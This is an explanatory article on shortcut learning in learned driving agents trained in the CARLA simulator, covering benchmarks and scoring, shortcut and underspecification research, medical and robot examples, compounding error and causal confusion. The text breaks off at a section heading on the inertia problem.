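# Shortcuts in learned driving agents, and what they show about shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

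## How are learned driving agents trained and tested in CARLA?

CARLA is an open-source simulator of road traffic. It renders towns, weather, vehicles and pedestrians, computes what one car's sensors would register at each moment, and moves that car according to the steering, throttle and brake commands that a program sends back. Researchers use it to develop learned driving agents, which are neural networks that drive from sensor data. It has become the most common simulator for testing them, partly because researchers can stage situations that would be dangerous or very rare on a real road.

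Agents trained in CARLA often drive by shortcuts. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails in situations where the intended rule would still work. The cue it follows in place of the intended one is called a proxy. For example, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that its agent avoided roadworks by reacting to the traffic cones. With the cones removed and the warning sign left standing, the agent ignored the obstacle. A test reveals a shortcut only if it includes a situation where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different actions, so it matters what agents learn from and which situations the usual tests include.

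### From an expert's recordings to a steering command

Most CARLA agents learn by imitation. An expert driver completes a large number of routes while the simulator logs the sensor readings and the expert's path. A network is then trained by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's recorded actions from the sensor readings, a method called behaviour cloning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the general approach back to ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands. Later systems on real roads copied human drivers, but in CARLA the expert is nearly always another program, because human driving data are costly to collect in a simulator.

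*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used agent of this kind in detail. Its expert follows hand-written rules. It steers towards the next point on a planned route that is at least 3.5 metres away. Its target speed is 4 metres per second, reduced to 3 inside intersections and to zero whenever it predicts a collision or a red-light violation. To predict collisions, it reads the other vehicles' positions, speeds and current control inputs from the simulator and calculates where each vehicle will be over the next second, or over the next four seconds at an intersection.

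An expert of this kind is called privileged because it works from the simulator's true state instead of camera images or LiDAR, the laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out that a privileged expert brakes for road users the agent's sensors cannot detect, and that it can drive with very small safety margins because it has the exact speed and acceleration of everyone else. The network has to copy both habits without the information behind them. It also cannot get that information while driving, at least in the public competition, where CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* forbid agents from using the simulator's ground truth.

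Chitta and colleagues let their expert drive about 3,500 short routes and saved two frames per second, 228,000 in all. Each frame pairs an observation with the expert's next four positions. The observation consists of images from three cameras, a LiDAR scan of the 32 by 32 metres in front of the car, the car's speed and a navigation hint. The four future positions are the waypoints, and the network has to predict them. Training adjusts the network so that the following sum becomes as small as possible on average over the data:

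loss = Σₜ ‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖₁, for t = 1, …, 4

Here wₜ is the expert's position at step t, ŵₜ is the network's prediction, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute forward and sideways errors. Chitta and colleagues add side tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting vehicles, which shape what the network extracts from its sensors. But the waypoint loss falls only when the predictions land closer to where the expert went. The formula has no term for a collision, a lane or a red light, and a network that places its waypoints correctly gets the same loss whether it does so for a good or a bad reason.

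The navigation hint specifies which way to go at a junction, which the agent cannot work out from its sensors. Early CARLA agents received a command such as "turn left" or "follow the lane". Many recent ones instead receive a target point, which is a map location on the planned route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports that target points lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average, so unlike commands they also carry information about the road's geometry. Agents often also receive their ego status, which consists of the car's own speed, acceleration and similar measurements.

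In TransFuser, two small feedback controllers convert the predicted waypoints into driving commands. One computes the desired speed from the spacing between the waypoints and sets the throttle and brake. The other computes the desired heading from their direction and sets the steering. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and produces new sensor readings, from which the network predicts new waypoints.

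### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Suppose that an agent has a slight habit of planning its path 20 centimetres to the right of the lane centre.

In open-loop (or offline) evaluation, researchers give the agent recorded situations and compare its waypoints with the path the expert took. Suppose an agent is wrong by 20 centimetres on every frame. The error doesn't build up, because each new frame puts the car back where the expert was, in the centre of the lane. The agent's average error is therefore 0.20 metres, which would look excellent. In *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the most accurate agent tested on recordings missed the expert's positions by 0.73 metres on average.

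In closed-loop evaluation the agent drives, and each action changes what it sees next. If it plans a path 20 centimetres to the right, the car moves there, and the next camera image shows the road from that position. The expert kept to the centre, so the training data contain few such images. The network may detect the offset and steer back, in which case the habit is harmless, or it may keep planning a path another 20 centimetres to the right of the car's current position. After four such shifts, a car 1.9 metres wide that started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has reached its edge. Both agents score 0.20 metres on the recordings, so that test cannot distinguish them.

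Researchers still use open-loop tests because they need no simulator, give the same result every time, and work with recordings from real roads, where letting an unproven agent drive would be unsafe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model and that its results vary from run to run. The tests on real recordings that matter most for comparison with CARLA are nuScenes and NAVSIM. nuScenes consists of 1,000 street scenes of about 20 seconds each, filmed with six cameras (*CLEAR*, 2026). *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test in which the agent makes a single plan from a real recording, and a simple simulation carries it out for four seconds while the other road users do not react.

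### Policy-induced shift and scenario shift

An agent can end up in unfamiliar circumstances for two quite different reasons.

Policy-induced shift is the difference between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the agent's own actions lead to. (A policy is the rule by which an agent maps what it observes to what it does.) In the example of the drifting car, the training data cover that kind of road, weather and traffic, and only the car's position is new. According to Guan and colleagues, a policy that departs from the expert's behaviour usually enters states that are rare in its training data, makes larger errors there, and may end up off the route or in a collision.

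Scenario shift is a change in the world that does not depend on what the agent does. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has the cleanest examples, in 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single alteration. For example, an animal crosses the road where a pedestrian would normally cross, or a parked vehicle stands at an unusual angle.

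We can tell the two apart by imagining the expert on the same route. The scenario has shifted if the expert would also run into the strange situation, but the agent's own policy is responsible if only the agent would get there. One can lead to the other, as when an agent swerves at an unfamiliar obstacle and stops at an angle to the road that appears in none of the expert recordings.

A test can cover one kind of shift without covering the other. Researchers can test for scenario shift without closed-loop driving, by recording unfamiliar scenes and scoring an agent on them offline. However, a recording of someone else's driving does not include the situations that the agent's own mistakes would have led to. A closed-loop test on familiar scenarios does include the results of the agent's own steering, but the scenarios are no different from those in training. Success on one of these tests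 is therefore weak evidence about how the agent handles the other kind of shift.

### Driving score and success rate

CARLA's main measure is the driving score. For a single route it is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. CARLA sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores

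100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its routes.

Success rate is the stricter measure. Jia and colleagues define it as the share of routes on which the agent reaches its destination within the allotted time and without a traffic violation. The run that scored 42 counts as a failure, and so would a run in which the agent ran one red light and got a driving score of 70.

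Multiplying the penalties can give an agent a higher score for stopping early on a long route. Take an agent that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it drives to the end, its ten collisions reduce the score to 100 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6. If it stops for good after 2 kilometres, it scores 20 × 0.60² = 7.2. According to CARLA, participants in its public competition worked out that they could score higher by ending a run early than by attempting the full route, and the organisers changed the formula for that reason in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with a coefficient of 0.70 for a vehicle collision and 0.40 for a red light. The agent with ten collisions now scores 12.5 for finishing and about 8.3 for stopping after 2 kilometres. The run that scored 42 under the old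 formula would now score about 48, so results from before and after the change are not comparable. Research papers have been slow to switch; Nguyen and colleagues were still multiplying penalties in December 2025.

### The CARLA benchmarks

These rules come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* include no penalty for slow driving, and TransFuser's expert drove at 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres per hour. Gerstenecker and colleagues write in *PlanT 2.0* that pedestrians became irrelevant at such speeds and that an agent could ignore stop signs. Version 2.0 added a penalty for driving slower than nearby traffic, along with 39 more demanding types of scenario. Jia and colleagues put its routes at 7 to 10 kilometres, and in June 2024 they found that every entry scored below 10 points out of 100.

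Longest6 is an alternative to the official CARLA Leaderboard that researchers can run on their own machines. Chitta and colleagues created it because one Leaderboard evaluation took more than 100 hours and each team had only 200 hours a month. It uses the six longest public routes in each of six towns, 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each, with dense traffic. Longest6 v2 later adapted the benchmark to the current version of CARLA, keeping the routes but leaving out the newer scenarios.

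Bench2Drive, by Jia and colleagues, uses short routes instead. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 scenario types, such as a parked car blocking the lane or a vehicle cutting in from a highway ramp. The reason was again that penalties multiply. An agent that completes 90% of a long route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. This spread can easily hide a real difference between two agents. Short routes with one scenario each reduce the problem and also show which skill failed. Bench2Drive has since become the default closed-loop benchmark for agents of this type, and Nguyen and colleagues reached a driving score of 95 on it.

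Two details of the protocol affect how far one can trust a Bench2Drive score. The first is that only some papers penalize slow driving. Wang and colleagues cite scores for the agent Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under the more common protocol, which omits the penalty and also relaxes the time limit. The second is that the benchmark's standard controller often discards the steering implied by the network's waypoints and aims the car at the target point instead, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck*. When they switched this behavior off and re-ran two well-known agents on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Ten routes is a small sample, but the size of UniAD's fall suggests that the controller had been correcting the agent's drift, which is the error closed-loop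 testing is meant to expose.

In all of these benchmarks, the agent's actions affect what happens next, but the test environment differs little from the one in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues observe in *Fail2Drive* that researchers typically train and test agents on the same CARLA scenarios, with the same small set of objects. Bench2Drive's official training set, for instance, has 10,000 clips covering the same 44 scenario types as the test, though the test routes vary the town and the weather. An agent that has learned to react to cones is not penalized in such a test, because the roadworks there have cones too.

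Agents seem to drive better in a town they were trained on. CARLA's official validation routes for version 2.0 run through a map called Town13. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed Town13 from the training data for their agent, PlanT 2.0, its score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, on a variant of the driving score that corrects for route length. They acknowledge that some of the drop may be due to less varied training data, because Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the original data and they replaced it by repeating data from the other towns.

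## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts?

An agent that reacts to traffic cones instead of roadworks makes a kind of mistake that is common in neural networks. The standard account comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they collected failures from image recognition, language processing and other fields and argued that these have a common origin. Later research disputes one of their main examples, but their definition of a shortcut is still used, for instance in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical images.

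### Which rules fit the data

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by location.

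They use this example to sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule a network could implement, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. A smaller set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training images. Some of these overfit, meaning they work only on the training images. The rules in a still smaller set also work on new images from the same distribution, that is, images that the same process generated and selected. (Testing on such images is an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed".) In the toy example, this set includes at least three rules, one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. Only the shape rule still works on a different distribution, where the objects have moved or changed size,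 so the other two are shortcuts.

Shape is the intended rule because people wanted a network that recognizes stars. The training images are the network's only information about that intention, and nothing in them makes shape the right answer.

### Why held-out validation misses shortcuts

In ordinary validation, researchers set aside a random part of the data, train the network on the rest and score it on the part it has not seen. This catches overfitting, because memorized answers don't help with new images. But a random split puts the same correlations into both parts. If the stars in the training images are at the top right, the stars in the validation images are too.

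Two rules f and g can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. If P is the distribution of the data, then

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

In the toy example, the right-hand side is zero for shape and location, so the two rules get the same validation score however many images the researchers collect. In realistic data, the right-hand side is usually small. Suppose roadworks without cones appear in one of every 10,000 frames, and a rule about cones and a rule about roadworks agree on all the others. Their scores then differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A larger validation set would measure this difference more precisely but wouldn't make it bigger.

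*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) instead tests networks only on cases where two rules disagree. The task is to judge whether a sequence of brackets is properly nested, but the training data also fit a simpler rule that requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every test sequence, such as "())(", has equal numbers but faulty nesting, so a network that learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that learned to count scores 0%.

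### When the shortcut gets the better score

In the examples so far, the intended rule does at least as well in validation as the shortcut, but it can also do worse. Suppose a label has two possible values and a network can see two cues. The causal cue reflects what determines the label and is right 90% of the time. The spurious cue is only correlated with the label but is right 95% of the time. If the two cues' errors are independent, the cases divide as follows. The last column gives the shares after the spurious correlation has reversed, so that the spurious cue is wrong 95% of the time.

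| | Training and held-out data | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Only the causal cue right | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Only the spurious cue right | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% |

A classifier that uses only the spurious cue scores 95% on held-out data and 5% after the reversal. One that uses only the causal cue scores 90% on both, so anyone choosing by validation score would choose the shortcut.

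Giving the classifier both cues does not help, because the most accurate rule for these data is still to follow the spurious cue every time. The cues disagree in 14% of the held-out cases, and the spurious cue is right in about two thirds of those (9.5 of the 14 percentage points). More data of the same kind would favor the same rule.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which shape was the causal cue and colour the spurious one. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, where a standard classifier reached almost 99% accuracy. When the correlation was reversed, so that colour matched the label only 2% of the time, its accuracy fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both conditions. Following colour alone would have scored 2% after the reversal, so the standard classifier must still have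 given shape some weight.

Spurious cues are common because some things often occur together and because people collect data in regular ways. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach. They argue that larger datasets rarely remove such correlations, since the additional photographs of cows show grass too. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) tested the effect of a stronger correlation, using the colours of buses and trucks. Raising the correlation from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy for trucks by 4.2% but lowered their detection score on an unbiased test by 21%.

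### A preference for easy features

Networks also take shortcuts when the intended features would have been sufficient. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Within each category, the changed pixel had the same position and colour in every image. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 94.01% accuracy on normal test images after ordinary training, but only 15.56% after training on the altered images. Guessing would give 10%.

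The objects in the altered photographs were still easy to recognize, since a network trained on normal images classified them with 99.52% accuracy. But when Wu and colleagues moved the pixels to images of other categories, the network trained with the pixels chose the category that matched the pixel 72.43% of the time. Even a network that had already learned the normal images switched to relying on the pixel when the researchers continued its training on the altered ones.

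Neural networks learn shortcuts partly because the training loss falls only while the network is still making errors or is unsure of its answers. Once an easy cue has brought the loss close to zero, learning anything harder can barely reduce it further. Geirhos and colleagues add that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours simple functions, and that the architecture affects which functions count as simple. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes location harder for it to use.

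*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this effect for a small case, a two-layer network whose intended task is to tell whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. The data also contain a spurious feature that predicts the label directly. The paper shows that this feature competes with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it. Large networks are much harder to analyse, and according to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), it is still unclear which correlations a network will pick up.

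Geirhos and colleagues cite a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant, as evidence that these networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures force a choice between two conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, measured how much each loss reduced performance, and found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape. This doesn't undermine the general account of shortcuts, but it calls for caution in identifying which cue a network uses, because two reasonable tests of the same kind of network pointed to different cues.

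### Underspecification

In the two-cue example, every well-trained classifier has the same defect because the defect improves its score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same validation score. Incidental details of training then determine which rule the network learns.

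They tested this by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Fifty copies of the image network ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the distorted ones.

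The random seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the real share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the copy, although all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test.

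*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same pattern in a recent speech recognition system. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others.

The remedy depends on the type of failure. If a model is underspecified, researchers may be able to use a better rule without lowering the validation score, and the difficulty is finding it. If the failure is structural, as in the two-cue example, the better rule has a lower validation score, so researchers have to change the data or accept the lower score.

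### Hospitals in X-rays, answers in half a question

The best-documented case in medicine comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

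The hospital was a proxy for pneumonia, since 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai were positive, against 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases from these two systems. It used the metal tokens that technicians place next to the patient, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

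Zech and colleagues then varied the proxy by building training sets of equal size, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, that differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the experiment makes it hard to blame the drop only on differences in Indiana's images. Geirhos and colleagues may go too far when they write that the original network had learned little about pneumonia. It still reached an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where it couldn't use differences between the hospitals. Some of that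 performance could come from finer proxies, though, such as the type of scanner a department uses.

In language processing, the classic case is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that never saw the premise. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer and 89.3% for the best model that saw both sentences. Crowdworkers had written SNLI's hypotheses, one for each label for each premise, which can leave clues to the label in the wording. For example, someone who needs a contradiction may just add a negation. The model also beat the most common answer on five of the nine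 other datasets in the study.

Researchers now run the same kind of test on models that process images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading 2025 models questions about images without showing them the images. On six benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, though this figure is not adjusted for lucky guesses. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

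Tests that remove an input show that a shortcut can solve the dataset, but not that a model with the full input uses that shortcut. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note this limitation of their own results on medical images in *MedQA-MM*. It also applies to tests in which driving agents score well without cameras.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot policies are closer to driving, because they too learn from recorded demonstrations and then act. A generalist robot policy is a single network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. Three of these policies were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the pool. All three moved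 to pick up a coke can instead, a task from another part.

Their explanation is that each laboratory films a few tasks from a few camera positions, so the camera position gives away the task. They express this mathematically for two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. Within each, task and viewpoint are independent. The normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

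4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but that only narrows the task down to four possibilities. If the sub-datasets share tasks or viewpoints, the possible correlation is weaker still.

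Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm. They further trained the policy π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each showing a different object from a different viewpoint, and then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The policy succeeded in 20% of attempts, often carrying out the task it had learned from that viewpoint. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success in the swapped test rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared.

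More variety in the training data can also make a policy generalize worse. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations of viewpoint and task dropped to zero. In the real experiment, the new demonstrations helped because they broke the link between viewpoint and task. These are small experiments, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which correlations the large policies rely on.

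A robotics benchmark can hide a policy's failure to use its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) compares a normal policy with one that never receives the instruction, on four sets of tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. In three sets, each scene is paired with a single task, and the policy without instructions succeeded in 86.0 to 99.6% of attempts, close to the normal policy's 92.0 to 98.8%. In the fourth set, where the same scene allows several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, compared with 97.4% for the normal policy.

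LIBERO is a closed-loop test, but like the CARLA benchmarks it uses familiar scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that policies with success rates above 90% on the standard benchmark failed almost completely when the objects were moved. On one set of tasks, two of the three policies never succeeded after this change, and the third succeeded 38% of the time.

### What changes when a model acts

Robots and driving agents are also subject to policy-induced shift, meaning that their own actions change the inputs they receive. A proxy can therefore stop working even if the environment stays the same, because the agent's errors may take it into situations where the proxy no longer predicts the right action. An X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem, because its answer for one patient doesn't affect which X-ray it receives next.

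Suppose a driving agent relies on a cue that leads to the wrong action in 1% of the expert's recorded frames. Over 1,000 of these frames, it makes about 10 errors. When the agent drives, however, an error at frame 100 might move the car to a position where the cue leads to the wrong action half the time. If the car does not recover, the agent makes about 450 errors in the remaining 900 frames instead of about 9. Sometimes the agent produces the cue itself, for example when it has learned to copy its own past actions.

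## Why can an agent predict the expert well and still drive badly?

Researchers give two explanations for why agents that match the expert on almost every recorded frame can still drive badly. One is compounding error, in which a mistake takes the agent into situations unlike those in its training data, where it makes more mistakes. The other is causal confusion, in which the network responds to something that accompanies the expert's decisions instead of what causes them. Many failures involve both, and researchers disagree about which is the real problem.

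### Compounding error

The standard mathematical account is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that an agent drives for T time steps and pays a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, for example 1 whenever it does something the expert would not do. Let ε be the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. An open-loop test on new recordings estimates this number. If J(π) is the expected total cost of the agent's policy and J(π*) is that of the expert, then

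J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the agent is in the same situations as the expert, so its chance of going wrong at any one step is about ε. After a mistake, we can't predict from the recordings what it will do, so the bound assumes the worst case, a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to penalties at no more than T steps, which gives T²ε.

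With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the agent makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 recorded steps. When the agent drives, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. The bound is somewhat loose, since a car that never recovers from its first mistake would have an expected cost of about 4.9. But Ross and colleagues point to problems where the extra cost does grow quadratically, so a drive twice as long has about four times the cost.

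To slow this growth, the training data have to include the situations that the agent gets itself into. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The agent then drives, the expert labels each situation the agent reached with the action it would have taken there, and the agent trains again on all the data collected so far. These rounds repeat many times. If ε now stands for the error rate in the agent's own situations, the bound becomes

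J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the same numbers give 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10. DAgger comes within a constant of this after enough rounds, and the constant does not grow with T.

Both results are upper bounds, so the actual cost may be lower. Once T reaches 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps in this example, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, T²ε equals the highest possible cost and the first bound rules nothing out. The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also assumes that ε is the same in both cases, but a network may well make more mistakes in the unusual situations it gets itself into than in the expert's. And u is small only if mistakes are easy to undo, as when a car can steer back to its lane.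 If a mistake puts the car in a ditch, the rest of the drive may be lost. In that case u is of the order of T, and the second bound is no better than the first. Finally, the bounds count actions as right or wrong, so the average error in metres that many open-loop tests report is not a value of ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a kart can fall off the track. A human supplied the correct steering. An agent trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of labelled data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart had stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained on its recordings often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had never seen the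 expert.

DAgger suits CARLA better than real roads because CARLA's expert program can label any situation at any time. On a real road, a human would have to judge the right steering angle while an unreliable agent was driving.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the other mechanism with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

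A causal graph shows what went wrong. Each arrow means that one thing influences another, and t is the current moment:

pedestrian at t−1 → pedestrian at t → braking at t

pedestrian at t−1 → braking at t−1 → light at t

The brake indicator light does not cause the expert to brake. The two are correlated in the recordings because a pedestrian who made the expert brake a moment ago, turning the light on, is usually still in the road and so makes the expert keep braking. When the agent drives, the light depends on the agent's own braking. If the agent has not braked yet, the light is off, and a network that relies on the light has no cue to start braking.

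In this graph, an intervention is a change someone makes to one variable from outside, such as switching on the light by hand, written do(light on). In the recordings, P(braking | light on) is high. But P(braking | do(light on)) is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking, because a driver does not brake in response to the light. A policy that relies only on the causes of the expert's actions keeps working when the agent's own behaviour changes the other variables.

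De Haan and colleagues tested whether an extra input can make a policy worse on five simple control tasks: getting a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a robot hop (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. In one version, the network also received the previous action, either as an additional number or as a small digit drawn on the screen. In the other, it received random noise instead of the number, or a screen without the digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the rewards of the policies without the previous action approached the expert's, while the policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the digit had the lower validation loss but still earned less reward.

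They found the same pattern in earlier results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two driving networks that were identical except that one received the car's past positions as input. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 versus 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions on average, versus 1.3 for the other network. It also had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although those counts varied widely.

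De Haan and colleagues found that a standard method could not identify the true causes of the expert's actions from recordings of MountainCar. Two of the network's three inputs were real causes, and the third, the previous action, was a false one. The method tests whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the preceding state and action are known. On its own, each input carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Given the preceding state and action, none carried more than 0.03 bits, and the false cause carried the most. The method fails because the preceding state and action almost completely determine the current state, which therefore adds almost no information.

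Their fix uses interventions instead. First, they train a single network under every hypothesis about which inputs matter. At each training step, they hide a random selection of the inputs and give the network a record of which ones are hidden. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ selections, so MountainCar has eight. Then they look for the right selection, either by having an expert label the situations where the resulting policies disagree most or by letting each policy drive for a while and comparing their total rewards.

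In MountainCar and Hopper, letting the policies act recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Expert labels also helped, and the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert labels did not work in the Atari games. The method also requires each input to describe one thing, which a single pixel does not, so de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each game image into 30 or 50 numbers. When they mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward after 20 expert labels fell from −140 to −165. They had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

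### An agent that copies itself

In these tests the misleading input was the previous action, which an agent can simply repeat and still score well on recorded driving. Suppose an expert in city traffic switches between "stop" and "go" every 20 seconds, and the recording has ten frames a second. The action then changes once in 200 frames, so an agent that always repeats the last action is right 99.5% of the time. An agent that looks at the traffic lights and chooses correctly in 98% of frames makes four times as many errors on the recordings, so the agent that copies gets the better validation score.

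When both agents drive, the copying agent starts at rest, so its last action is "stop", and it repeats that forever without moving. It is wrong whenever the light is green, which is half the time. The other agent makes a brief mistake in one frame out of 50 and still gets through the town. The copying agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 50%, although the streets, lights and traffic are the same.

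On the recordings, an agent that misses the change from "stop" to "go" receives the expert's "go" as the last action in the next frame, so it is right again for the next 20 seconds. When the agent drives, its own wrong "stop" becomes its next input. The agent copies the last action because of causal confusion, and this feedback can make a single missed change last for the rest of the drive.

### The inertia problem

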